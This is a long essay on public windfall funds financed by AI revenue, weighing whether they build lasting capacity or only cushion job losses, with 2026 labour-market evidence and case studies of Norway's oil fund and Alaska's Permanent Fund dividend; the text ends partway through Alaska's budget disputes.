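# Can AI Windfall Funds Build Lasting Capacity, or Only Cushion Job Losses?

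## What a windfall fund does, and how to tell capacity from cushion

A windfall is public revenue that runs well above its normal level and may not last. Most well-known windfalls come from oil, gas and minerals. Many governments that receive one put part of the money into a windfall fund, a public fund that saves, invests or distributes it under set rules. These funds are usually called sovereign wealth funds, a wider term that also covers funds built from trade surpluses or ordinary budget money. The AI boom has raised revenue for some governments that have no oil, and it has also made many of their citizens afraid for their jobs. This has led to the idea of a fund that would spend the gains from AI on the people who lose out from it.

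A windfall fund can build lasting capacity, meaning skills, firms, infrastructure and institutions that keep producing income after the windfall ends. Or it can serve as a cushion, with payments that replace lost income without changing what people or places can earn. A household that loses a salary needs these payments because a training course will not pay that month's rent, but the payments stop when the money runs out.

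### Where the money comes from and what the rules govern

AI produces public revenue in three ways. The simplest is ordinary taxation. When a chipmaker's profits jump, so does its tax bill, without any change in the law. South Korea's fund relies on this. Governments can also tax data centres' buildings, equipment or electricity. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centre electricity use, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). Finally, the public can own shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill aims to achieve this through a one-time tax on large AI firms, based on their stock.

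Each kind of revenue has its own weakness. Revenue from profits taxes can collapse within a year. Electricity use is easy to tax because utilities already meter it, but Faivre and Cen warn that firms may move their computing abroad for a lower rate. A shareholding is already an asset, so the government doesn't need the discipline to save it, but its value moves with the stock market. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats part of a country's AI as foreign-owned. The income on that part leaves the country, so a place can lose jobs to AI and collect almost nothing from it.

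A fund is mostly a set of rules, whatever the source of its money. The deposit rule sets how much revenue goes in and when, and the spending rule sets how much may be taken out each year and for what. The investment mandate sets which assets the managers may own and whether they may invest at home or abroad. Some funds also pay a dividend, a regular cash payment to every resident or citizen.

Chile has a good deposit rule. An independent committee estimates the long-run copper price and the trend level of the economy, the government budgets as if both were at those levels, and the surplus revenue of a boom goes into a fund (van der Ploeg and Venables, 2011, *Natural Resource Wealth*). The fund held nearly $20 billion in late 2008, and the government drew on it when the copper price collapsed. Nigeria had a similar account, which reached $30 billion in 2008 but was empty by 2011, with most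 of the withdrawals unaccounted for.

Unclear aims can damage a fund as much as theft can. In *The Role of Sovereign Wealth Funds in Saving, Stabilization, and Generating Income*, Rietveld (2020) describes how the Canadian province of Alberta set up a fund in 1976 to be fair to future generations, diversify the economy and improve the quality of life, without ranking these aims. The province capped income-earning investments at 15 percent of the fund's assets. Its subsidized business loans went bad, and the government had to cover the losses. The government also halved the fund's 30 percent share of resource revenue in 1982 and suspended deposits in 1987. Rietveld concludes that secondary mandates for local development become a problem when they undermine saving. This is a difficulty for an AI fund, which may exist solely to support local development.

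### Why save a windfall, and where to invest it

The standard case for saving is the permanent-income argument: a government should set its spending by what it can sustain permanently, not by this year's receipts. For example, a region might receive 1 billion a year for ten years and earn 4 percent a year after inflation on its savings. Later money is worth less today, so each payment is divided by 1.04 for every year until it arrives, which gives the ten payments a present value of about 8.1 billion. The region can spend 4 percent of that, or 324 million, every year indefinitely. It saves the other 676 million in each of the ten years, and by the end the fund holds 8.1 billion, enough to earn 324 million a year. In general, sustainable yearly spending is *r* × *V*, where *r* is the rate of return after inflation and *V* is the present value of the whole windfall.

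But *V* depends on how long the boom lasts. If the revenue stops after three years, the region has saved only about 2.1 billion, which yields 84 million a year, and it must cut its new spending by three quarters. A stricter policy, the bird-in-hand rule that Norway adopted, avoids this by counting revenue only once it has been received. The region saves the full billion each year and spends only the return on what it has already saved. After three years it would have 3 billion and an income of 120 million a year. Nobody knows how long AI revenue will last, which is a good argument for the stricter rule.

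Hartwick's rule, which the economist John Hartwick published in 1977, leads to a similar conclusion based on a country's total wealth. A country that uses up a mineral should reinvest all the revenue in physical capital, infrastructure and education to keep its total wealth constant. As Van der Ploeg and Venables point out, the rule is optimal only under strict conditions, including a constant population and no technical progress, but it is still a useful yardstick. By their account, Nigeria could have multiplied its capital outside the oil industry about fivefold by reinvesting all its oil income. The rule applies only loosely to AI because AI revenue doesn't come from using up a mineral, but an AI boom may use up the earning power of the work it replaces. A region that spends its AI taxes while that earning power declines is running down its wealth, much as an oil state does when it consumes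 its oil revenue.

Neither argument shows where to invest. In the simplest version of the model, a place that can borrow freely at the world interest rate should put all its windfall savings into foreign assets, because any domestic project worth doing was already worth doing with borrowed money. Poor countries are different, because lenders charge them more as their debts grow. *Harnessing Windfall Revenues* (van der Ploeg and Venables, 2010) finds that the best policy for such a country favours domestic capital and debt reduction, and lets today's citizens consume more than the permanent-income rule would, since their grandchildren will probably be richer anyway. For example, if a country pays 9 percent on its debt and foreign shares earn 4 percent, spending 100 million on debt repayment saves 9 million a year, while the same sum in shares earns 4 million. A road or power line that returns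 more than 9 percent is better still.

A declining region of a rich country falls between these cases. Its firms can borrow at national rates, which is a reason to hold the fund's assets elsewhere. But its local government may face debt limits and a shrinking tax base, and may be unable to finance a college or rail link that would repay its cost. Investing the windfall at home makes sense to the extent that a lack of money was holding such projects back.

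Growiec and colleagues argue that if AI comes to perform every essential task, income will shift to the owners of computing hardware and robots, and only policies that spread the ownership of that capital, or the income from it, will reduce inequality for long. A fund's portfolio of shares would then be a lasting asset, but the skills an accountant gained from retraining would not. This conclusion depends on full automation. In their scenario where AI remains a tool, human work keeps a substantial share of income, and skills are still worth paying for.

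### How spending at home goes wrong

Dutch disease is the loss of other export industries when windfall spending pushes up wages, prices or the exchange rate. The government spends the money on things the region must produce for itself, such as buildings and services. Builders and electricians become scarce, and their wages rise. A factory that sells abroad has to match those wages but can't raise its prices, because its customers can buy elsewhere, so it shrinks. When the windfall ends, the factory may be gone, along with the skills its workers would have picked up. Van der Ploeg and Venables cite a study of 135 countries in which a resource windfall was associated with a fall in other exports equal to 35 to 70 percent of the windfall. They add that the effect is weaker where workers are idle, because the spending then doesn't draw workers away from exporters. Spending in a town full of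 office workers laid off because of AI should therefore do less harm than the same spending in a boomtown, at least if it calls for skills those workers have.

A government can also increase useful investment only so fast. Good projects need engineers, planners and honest procurement, and a government that doubles its investment budget overnight has no more of these than before. Training more engineers and planners takes people who already have those skills. Van der Ploeg and Venables report an estimate that only about half of public investment in developing countries turns into usable capital. They suggest a "parking fund", which holds the money abroad until the region can spend it well. But displaced workers want help now, which creates political pressure to spend the money sooner.

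Fund money can also replace spending that the government would have made anyway, which is called substitution. Suppose a state spends 100 million a year on training. A new fund adds 50 million, and the legislature cuts its own contribution to 60 million. Total spending rises by only 10 million, yet the fund's managers can truthfully report spending 50 million on training. Windfalls can replace taxes too. On average, domestic tax revenue falls by around 20 cents for each dollar of oil and gas revenue. Lower taxes may be a good use of a windfall, but they differ from the fund's stated purpose. Private borrowing can also offset public saving. Kazakhstan saved about two thirds of its oil and gas revenue from 2004 to 2008, while private foreign debt grew by around $30 billion and fed a property boom that later collapsed.

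### Telling capacity from cushion

Household income, the natural measure of whether a fund is helping, can be badly misleading. Suppose a region loses 100 million a year in wages and receives 60 million in transfers. Its household income falls by only 40 million, but its own tax base shrinks by the full 100 million. A neighbouring region loses the same wages and receives no transfers, but its new firms pay 40 million in wages. Its households are worse off at first, because their income falls by 60 million.

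| Change from before the job losses (millions a year) | Household income while transfers last | Household income after they end | Local tax base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with 60 million in transfers | −40 | −100 | −100 |
| Region with 40 million in new wages | −60 | −60 | −60 |

The masking is greater than the table shows. Families spend part of the 60 million in local shops, and the shop workers' pay then appears in the statistics as ordinary private earnings, though it too depends on the transfers. Paying people for work instead of sending them cheques doesn't help much either. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use the revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. These wages would temporarily restore the tax base, and tight labour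 markets do give workers bargaining power. But if the payroll ends with the windfall, the region falls back to where it was, apart from any skills people gained on the job.

Four questions follow, and they apply to every fund from here on.

- Did income outside the windfall industry grow? This has to exclude businesses that live on the fund's own spending, and it needs a comparison with similar places that had no fund.
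- Did displaced workers' earnings recover? Enrolment in courses and even re-employment are weak evidence, because a new job may pay far less than the old one.
- Was the spending additional? The figure to look at is total spending on the purpose, from all sources, against what the government would probably have spent without the fund.
- Did the gain survive the end of the money? A region's own-source revenue, which it raises from its own economy and not from transfers, is often the clearest sign. Where the money is still flowing, the answer is a forecast.

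A fund can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, one that holds only foreign shares may pay out for a century without bringing any new industry to the region.

### What the 2026 evidence shows about lost jobs

In late 2026 there is no sign of mass unemployment from AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers through June and found no economy-wide displacement. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). Goldman Sachs economists expect displacement to have a larger impact only after 2027 (Cameron, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, 2026). *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) also finds no decline in US payroll through early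 2026, but notes that a slowly spreading technology and one with no effect would look the same in such data.

The job losses researchers have found are among young workers. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations (those whose tasks AI can do or speed up) is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of less-exposed workers of the same age. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives the absolute changes behind this gap. From November 2022 to June 2026, young workers' employment fell 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose 10 percent in the rest, so roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by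 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same damage in unemployment. Graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees, even counting people who had stopped looking but wanted a job. The two results are compatible if graduates are settling for worse jobs, since a law graduate working in a café counts as employed. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, is harder to reconcile with Fairlie and Wu. It finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially for the young.

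The evidence is weakest on whether AI caused the job losses. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US count 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied, but Irwin and Brown note that the researchers also point to higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring. The gap in the payroll data persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for interest rates and exclude technology firms, but it narrows when they allow for education, and some of it predates generative AI. They call their findings descriptive, not causal. Employers' own explanations deserve particular caution. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, but Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that a chief executive would rather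 blame AI than admit to having hired too many people.

The best regional data on AI-related job losses come from California. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Claims did rise sharply, and stay high, among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they were also elevated in technology sectors and among exposed college graduates. The Bay Area is also home to the AI industry, so the losses there are close to the money, but that may not be true elsewhere. Brookings notes that much exposed work, such as office administration, is spread fairly evenly across the country. A displaced clerk may therefore find another job nearby, but a fund confined to a data centre county or a chipmaking region would miss most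 such people.

How the losses happen matters just as much for a fund's design. Kaymak finds that exposed workers are not losing jobs faster but are taking longer to find new ones, and the payroll study traces the gap among the young mainly to reduced hiring. Most support for displaced workers starts from a layoff, so there is a former employer, a claim and an old wage to replace. A 23-year-old whom nobody hired has none of these. For people like that, we have to ask whether their whole age group ends up earning what the previous one did, instead of asking about displaced workers' earnings.

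## Norway: oil savings held abroad, capacity built elsewhere

Norway owns the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global. It held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or $2.3 trillion according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). This is about $410,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. Norway also has a strong economy outside oil, with unemployment of about 2 percent, but the fund did not build most of it. The fund owns only foreign assets, and the government made its first deposit in 1996, 25 years after oil production began. By then, Norwegian firms and workers had gained their oil skills through other policies.

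### How money enters and leaves the fund

The state puts all its petroleum income, minus its own costs in the industry, into the fund. In *Revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026* (2026), Norway's finance ministry (Finansdepartementet) expected this to come to 686 billion kroner in 2026. Taxes and fees on oil companies supply 58 percent of it, the state's direct shares in oil and gas fields supply another 38 percent, and the rest is dividends from Equinor, the majority state-owned oil company. An arm of the central bank invests the money in foreign shares and bonds, with a little in property. Parliament then passes a budget in which ordinary spending exceeds ordinary revenue, and the fund covers the gap. For 2026 the ministry put the gap at 466 billion kroner, which leaves about 219 billion as new saving.

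The spending rule limits the gap. Since 2001, governments have aimed to draw no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, on average over time. They first assumed a return of 4 percent, then in 2017 lowered it to 3 percent, starting in 2018. The rule applies to a smoothed gap, which excludes one-off items and the effects of the business cycle. The smoothed draw for 2026 is 579 billion kroner, far above the actual transfer, mainly because a change in payment dates brought two tax instalments into the same January.

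In 2026, war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices, and the ministry raised its forecast of the year's petroleum income by 164 billion kroner. Without the rule, the government could have spent all of that at once. Saved in the fund, the money supports about 5 billion kroner of extra spending a year at 3 percent. In the same budget revision, the government proposed using about 5 billion kroner less from the fund than parliament had approved.

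The foreign-only mandate protects exporters from Dutch disease by keeping most of the money out of the domestic economy until the budget draws on it. It also spares the fund's managers from political requests to rescue struggling local companies, which are harder to resist in countries that tell their funds to invest at home. Norway also has a small domestic fund, the Government Pension Fund Norway, which invests in Norwegian and other Nordic companies. At the start of 2026 it held about 417 billion kroner, about 2 percent of the two funds' combined value.

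The fund now pays for just over a quarter of state spending. The government proposed to use 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, or 2.7 percent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget deal on 25 November added 7.4 billion, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reports.

Norway stays below 3 percent because a fall in the value of such a large fund can force the government to cut its use of fund money sharply. In the 2000s, yearly oil income added more than 20 percent to the fund's value on average, so new money quickly made up for any losses. Oil income now adds only about 5 percent. Finansdepartementet calculated that if share prices behaved as they did after 2007, a government that drew exactly 3 percent every year would have to cut its use of fund money by more than 170 billion kroner in the first year. If it spread the adjustment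 over about three years, the first cut would still be nearly 90 billion, almost as much as the state's whole education budget. Over nearly ten years, the first cut would shrink to about 30 billion, but the government could move that slowly only if it had drawn less than 3 percent in normal times. If share prices instead followed their path in the 1970s, the fund would be worth less than today, after inflation, for more than 11 years.

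The rule also lets spending rise quickly when markets do. The smoothed draw on the fund grew from 412 billion kroner in 2024 to 579 billion in 2026. Military aid to Ukraine explains part of the increase, but the rule allowed it because the fund's value had grown by about a third in two years. The ministry links part of the recent strength of share prices to investors' faith in technology, so some of Norway's public spending probably already depends on the AI boom.

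### Where the firms and skills came from

Oil companies found the large Ekofisk field in 1969 and began producing in 1971. In 1972 parliament founded a state oil company, Statoil, which is now Equinor. The same year the government began requiring oil companies to buy Norwegian goods and services whenever these matched foreign ones on price, quality and delivery. A new government office reviewed the oil companies' lists of bidders and could press the companies to add Norwegian firms. The government had leverage because it decided who would get the next field.

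From 1979 Norway also used that leverage to bring in research. Foreign companies that wanted licences signed agreements to carry out in Norway at least half of the research needed to develop a field. Much of this work went to the technical university in Trondheim and its partner institute, SINTEF, which trained engineers for the whole industry. Statoil learned on the job at the giant Statfjord field, which the American company Mobil ran until Statoil, the largest owner, took over as operator in 1987.

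These policies had drawbacks. Statoil overspent so badly on its Mongstad refinery in the late 1980s that its chief executive had to leave. Much of the new industry also depended on oil investment, so Norwegian suppliers cut tens of thousands of jobs after the oil price fell in 2014. Norway largely stopped favoring its own suppliers when it joined the European single market in 1994. By then, many of them could win contracts without that help.

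Wage bargaining helped protect the rest of the economy. In Norway, unions and employers in export manufacturing negotiate first, and their settlement becomes the norm for everyone else. This makes it harder for a well-funded oil company or ministry to start a round of raises that a factory selling abroad can't match. Actual raises can differ from the norm, as in 2025, when the norm was 4.4 percent and wages rose by 4.9 percent. The system also failed in the 1970s, when the government spent oil income before it had arrived and wages rose so fast that the authorities froze them in 1978.

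### How much oil taught other industries

Economists long expected Dutch disease to make a country less productive, because they assumed that people learn mostly in factories. Bjørnland and Thorsrud (2014), in *Boom or gloom?*, tested whether people in the oil industry might also learn things that are useful in other industries. They used a Bayesian dynamic factor model, a statistical method that condenses many data series for individual industries into a few common driving forces, such as activity in the resource sector, world demand and commodity prices. They could then trace how a change in one of these forces affects output and productivity in each industry.

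One study found substantial productivity spillovers from the resource sector in both Norway and Australia. Industries that sell only at home, such as construction and services, still grew faster than those that compete with foreign firms. Higher commodity prices helped mainly when strong world demand caused them. In Australia, price rises from other causes crowded out the industries exposed to foreign competition, a pattern known as Dutch disease. Australia does not save its mineral revenue in a fund like Norway's, so this contrast fits the view that saving abroad protected Norwegian exporters. But the two countries also differ in their wage bargaining and in what they mine, and a comparison of two cases can't separate these causes.

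A later paper, *Dutch Disease Dynamics Reconsidered* (Bjørnland, Thorsrud and Torvik, 2019), models how both oil spending and the movement of workers into oil affect productivity. In Norwegian data, more oil activity significantly raises productivity in other industries, including manufacturing, but a rise in the oil price does not. The paper attributes the gain to experience that firms acquire by supplying the oil industry, and the effect has grown as these suppliers have become more important.

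This is probably the most useful finding from Norway for a windfall fund. A jump in the price of a country's export raises its government's tax receipts without its firms learning anything. Domestic firms learn by doing difficult work for the booming industry, and a fund that buys foreign shares doesn't contribute to that.

### Has the money made Norway complacent?

In 2025 Martin Bech Holte, an economist who once led the consulting firm McKinsey in Norway, published the bestseller *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The Country That Became Too Rich"). He argues that easy money has weakened the whole economy. In his view, politicians who can draw on the fund don't have to choose between projects, so they approve poor ones and tolerate waste. He also argues that a growing public sector competes with private firms for workers, and that people feel less need to work hard or take risks.

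The slowdown he points to is real. The government's Productivity Commission reported in 2015 that output per hour in mainland Norway, the economy without offshore oil and gas, had grown by about 3 percent a year in the decade to 2005 and by less than 1 percent a year since. Other indicators are also weak. *Budsjettforslag 2027 overfor departementene*, a proposal for research funding, puts research and development at 1.8 percent of GDP in 2024, against a target of 3 percent by 2030. Companies account for 0.89 percentage points, less than half of the 2 points the government wants from them. *Er det dette skattepengane mine går til?* (Vigsnæs, 2024), a guide to the state budget that its publisher updated in October 2026, reports about 9 million working days lost to sickness from April to June 2026, 29 percent more than in the same months of 2020.

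Economists who disagree with Holte mostly accept the slowdown and dispute its cause. Productivity growth also fell in rich countries without an oil fund. In Norway it fell around 2005, when the fund was a small fraction of its present size and paid for much less of the budget. Immigration after 2004 brought many workers into lower-paid industries, which lowers average output per hour even if nobody becomes less productive. Norway's productivity is still high by international standards.

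Some of the figures are also less bleak than they look. Statistics Norway revised the national accounts in November 2025 and raised mainland GDP by an average of 4 percent for the latest five years. If that whole gain had built up over twenty years, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which would make the slowdown smaller but not remove it. Research spending looks low partly because it is measured against total GDP, which includes oil and gas. It is about 2.2 percent of mainland GDP. The sickness figures start from the first spring of the pandemic, an odd base for a trend, and Vigsnæs notes that Norwegians are healthier than they were two years ago.

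Holte's charge about productivity therefore remains unproven, but his point about budgets is stronger. When the government adopted the spending rule in 2001, it said the extra money should go towards raising growth through research, education, infrastructure and lower taxes, but the rule does not enforce this. The November budget deal includes 750 million kroner to electrify heavy transport and 400 million more for railway maintenance, but also cheaper diesel, a monthly public transport pass at 499 kroner and more dental care for people over 75. These may all be good policies, but most of them help people now and do little to raise their future earnings.

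### Capacity or cushion

Norway's economy has grown well outside the oil industry, but mainland GDP is a flawed measure of that growth because it includes public services that the fund helps to pay for. The smoothed draw on the fund equals 12.6 percent of the mainland economy, so part of the non-oil economy depends on oil money. The spillover studies are better evidence because they look at productivity in separate industries, including ones that compete abroad. Sweden and Denmark also grew rich with far less oil or none, so Norway would probably have had some of its success without oil.

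The fund offers little evidence on whether displaced workers recover their earnings, because nobody designed it to help them do so. Norway relies on unemployment insurance, health benefits and training that every resident can use, whatever caused the job loss. DFØ's *Sånn er staten 2026* (2026), an overview by the government's agency for public management, shows that national insurance, which covers pensions and benefits for sick and disabled people, accounts for 34 percent of state spending outside petroleum. Research and education account for 3 percent, though this excludes most spending on schools, which local governments run. Low unemployment is encouraging but doesn't show what displaced workers earn in their new jobs.

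Norway's fund is not designed to finance additional spending. Its money goes into the general budget, where it pays for services that other countries fund with taxes. To replace the money it is taking from the fund in 2026, the government would have to raise its mainland tax revenue by more than a third. Nobody can say which hospitals or tax cuts would exist without the fund, or therefore how much of its money became investment.

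The fund can keep paying after the last field closes, if returns hold up and governments respect the rule. In 2000 the state's oil and gas in the ground was worth more than ten times as much as the fund, and now the fund is worth five times as much as what remains. But its income comes from foreign companies, and the state's own-source revenue covers less than three quarters of its spending. DFØ also notes that government projections show state revenue shrinking as a share of the economy while spending grows. By the definitions used here, the fund is a very durable cushion, and the supplier industry, the engineers and the bargaining system are the lasting capacity.

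### What came before oil, and what a region cannot copy

Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil. It had shipyards, a large merchant fleet and engineers who had built dams and power stations, so its firms could learn to make platforms. It also had practice bargaining with foreign investors. Early in the twentieth century it let foreign companies develop its waterfalls on the condition that the installations would eventually pass to the state. The spending rule depends on these habits because it is a guideline that most parties in parliament support, and a majority could ignore it in any year's budget.

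A region inside a larger country lacks several of Norway's tools. It has no currency of its own, so buying assets elsewhere can't hold down an exchange rate, although doing so can still keep local wages and rents from rising too fast. It usually can't set national wage norms or the main tax on company profits. National and international trade rules may forbid it to favour local suppliers, as they now restrict Norway. The national government may also cut the region's grants if the region saves. Oil companies had to come to Norway for the oil, but many AI companies can go elsewhere if a region demands too much.

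The size of the fund matters too. At 2.7 percent a year, Norway's fund yields about $11,000 per resident, which goes into public services instead of a cash dividend like Alaska's. A region that saved $5,000 per resident would get only $135 per person each year at the same rate. That would be too little to build a college or a rail link, so the region would have to spend the capital itself.

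## Alaska and Nauru: funds used mainly for consumption

Alaska is a closer precedent than Norway for a state or province that wants to save AI revenue, because it is a region of a larger country. It has saved part of its oil income for almost 50 years, and since 1982 it has paid residents a cash dividend out of the investment returns. The dividend is an obvious model for proposals to pay Americans a share of AI profits. It has reduced poverty, and the best study found no sign that it reduced employment. But every year the dividend competes with schools and the university for the same money, and Alaska has no broad tax to make up the difference. Nauru, a small island country in the Pacific, did much worse. Its government spent and borrowed against its phosphate savings until almost nothing was left.

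### The fund's rules

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for drilling rights around Prudhoe Bay, and legislators soon spent the money. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25 percent of mineral royalties, the landowner's share of production, into a permanent fund. A later law raised the 25 percent to 50 percent for leases issued after 1980, but Rietveld notes that Alaska had leased its largest fields before then. The rule also excludes state taxes on oil production and company profits, so the fund receives much less than a quarter of all oil revenue.

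The fund has two accounts. The principal holds the saved royalties, and the constitution forbids legislators to spend it. Interest, rents and profits from selling assets go into the earnings reserve account, which a simple majority of legislators can spend on anything. Since 1982 they have used part of it to pay an equal dividend to almost everyone who has lived in Alaska for a year, including children. A formula in state law sets the total at about half of the fund's average yearly earnings. Legislators followed it until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend after oil prices fell. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation regardless of the formula.

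A 2018 law limits the total withdrawal each year to 5 percent of the fund's average market value over five earlier years, down from an initial 5.25 percent. Before this, the money available depended on which assets the managers happened to sell. Using an average also smooths out market swings. The draw for the budget year that began in July 2026 is $4.0 billion. That is about 4.4 percent of the fund's value at the time, $91.9 billion, because the average still includes years when the fund was smaller. The draw has to cover both the dividend and public services, and the law doesn't say how to divide it. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska Celebrates the Permanent Fund's First 50 Years* (2026) puts the draw at more than 60 percent of the state's unrestricted revenue, the part that legislators can spend as they choose. The fund therefore already pays more towards the budget than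 oil does, as its founders hoped.

A 5 percent draw is demanding, well above Norway's 3 percent. The Alaskan fund earned 6.27 percent a year over the five years to July 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Committed to Alaskans* (2026). That would cover the draw and preserve purchasing power only if inflation were below about 1.3 percent, and it was much higher. New royalties make up some of the difference, but they came to $535 million in the year to June 2026, while the state withdrew $3.8 billion.

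In June 2024, the earnings account held $4.4 billion in realized earnings beyond the next year's draw, enough for little more than one further draw (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2025). By June 2026 this had grown to $10.6 billion, enough for more than two and a half, according to the corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). Most of the increase came from a strong year in the markets, but legislators also skipped a transfer of about $1.5 billion that would have protected the principal from inflation. If the account ran out, the state would lose its main source of revenue while the fund still held tens of billions of dollars that the state could not legally spend.

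Legislators have skipped such transfers before. Rietveld counts just over $1.4 billion that they failed to move for 2016 to 2018, and another $199 million in royalties that ordinary law, but not the constitution, required them to save in 2018 and 2019. They later made up for this with much larger transfers, including one of $4 billion. New Mexico fared worse with a fund that had no constitutional rule. The state meant to save half of its severance taxes, which are taxes on extracting oil, gas and minerals, but only 6 percent reached the fund from 2010 to 2013. An AI fund whose deposits depend on ordinary law would face the same risk whenever a budget was short.

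### What the dividend does to work and poverty

Alaska's dividend passed $3,200 in 2022, when oil prices were high (Schena, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, 2026). In 2025 it was $1,000, the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs (Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

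Economists expect people with more unearned income to work a little less. Because every Alaskan receives the dividend, researchers can't test this by comparing recipients with neighbours who get nothing. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) instead compares Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before the first dividend. For employment, the blend combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. It matched Alaska's employment rate in 1977 to 1981 and roughly matched its mix of ages, education and industries. Any later gap between Alaska and the blend is an estimate of the dividend's effect.

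From 1982 to 2014, the share of Alaskans in work averaged only 0.1 percentage points above that of the blend. Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times with other states and starting years to see how large a gap could arise by chance. About 94 percent of these runs produced a larger one. The share of people working part-time did rise, by 1.8 percentage points from a base of about 10 percent, mostly among married women.

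They suggest that two effects offset each other. Studies of lottery winners imply that the dividend should lower the employment rate by 1.7 percentage points, as some people choose to work less. But recipients also spend the money in local shops and restaurants, which then hire, and earlier research on local spending implies that this raises the rate by 1.0 point. The predicted net loss of 0.7 points can't be ruled out, because the study's margin of error is about 3 points either way. Jones and Marinescu also found signs that people worked less in industries that sell outside the state, but little change in industries that serve local customers. They call this evidence only suggestive, but the pattern resembles a mild case of Dutch disease.

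Bacher, Herrera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Jones & Marinescu (2022)*, reran the analysis with other software, comparison variables and statistical methods. None of their versions showed a fall in employment. The rise in part-time work was less robust. It shrank to between 0.3 and 1.1 points when they matched Alaska on more characteristics, and was at or near zero when they used two newer methods. They also point out that five years of data is a short basis for a comparison spanning more than thirty. Neither paper establishes whether Alaskans came to earn more per hour, which would be better evidence of capacity. Jones and Marinescu looked at hourly earnings but found no combination of states that matched Alaska well enough.

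The effect on poverty is clearer. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, estimated that since 1990 the dividend has cut the number of Alaskans below the poverty line by 20 to 40 percent. Among Indigenous people in rural Alaska, the poverty rate would be 28 percent without the dividend and is less than 22 percent with it. The dividend lowers child poverty by up to 5 points, from 15 percent to 10. These estimates count only the direct effect of the cash on family income. The effect has weakened since 2000 as dividends have lost value to inflation, as one would expect of a cushion. Children who grow up less poor might also learn more and earn more later, but that is still unproven. Saport (2019), in *New ISER report*, describes a research review in which the economist Mouhcine Guettabi identified the dividend's effect on education as one of the main gaps.

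Even a generous dividend does little for someone who loses a job. A payment of $1,200 replaces 2 percent of a $60,000 salary. Alaska spends about $800 million a year to pay everyone that amount, and the same money would give $30,000 each to about 27,000 displaced workers. But a universal dividend also reaches young people who were never hired, and no one has to prove that AI caused a job loss.

### The yearly contest with schools and the university

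In June 2019 Governor Mike Dunleavy, who had promised a dividend of about $3,000, vetoed more than $440 million of state spending. The University of Alaska lost $130 million, over 40 percent of its state funding (Bates, 2019, *Alaska's State Budget Is Slumping*). Its president called this the largest cut in the university's 100-year history (University of Alaska Anchorage, 2019, *Johnsen says Governor's veto to UA budget will be devastating*), and it followed cuts in four of the previous five years. Every $100 on the dividend costs the state about $65 million, so taking $200 off each dividend would have covered the university's loss.

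Legislators failed to override the veto, but in August the governor settled for a smaller cut. The University of Alaska (2019) announced it would lose $70 million over three years from a base of $327 million. That year's dividend was $1,606, less than the $3,000 the governor had wanted. Guettabi and his colleague Nolan Klouda had estimated that the original vetoes would eliminate 4,200 jobs in the short term and push more students and professionals to leave. Both worked for the university, as Bates notes, and the final cut was about half the size of the original.

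In 2025, by contrast, lawmakers approved a dividend of $1,000 instead of the roughly $3,900 Dunleavy proposed. They also passed what a budget leader called the largest single increase in school funding in state history, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska Legislature adjourns a day early in smoothest ending in 20 years*, and overrode the governor's veto of the education bill. The dividend was still one of the biggest items in the budget, costing $685 million compared with $1.4 billion for the education department, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The same article reports that dividends since 2020 have been larger in election years.

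In 2026 the governor again asked for a dividend close to what the old formula would give. The Juneau Independent reported that his budget would have spent more than half of the state's reserve fund. The House, the Senate and a joint committee each arrived at a different figure.

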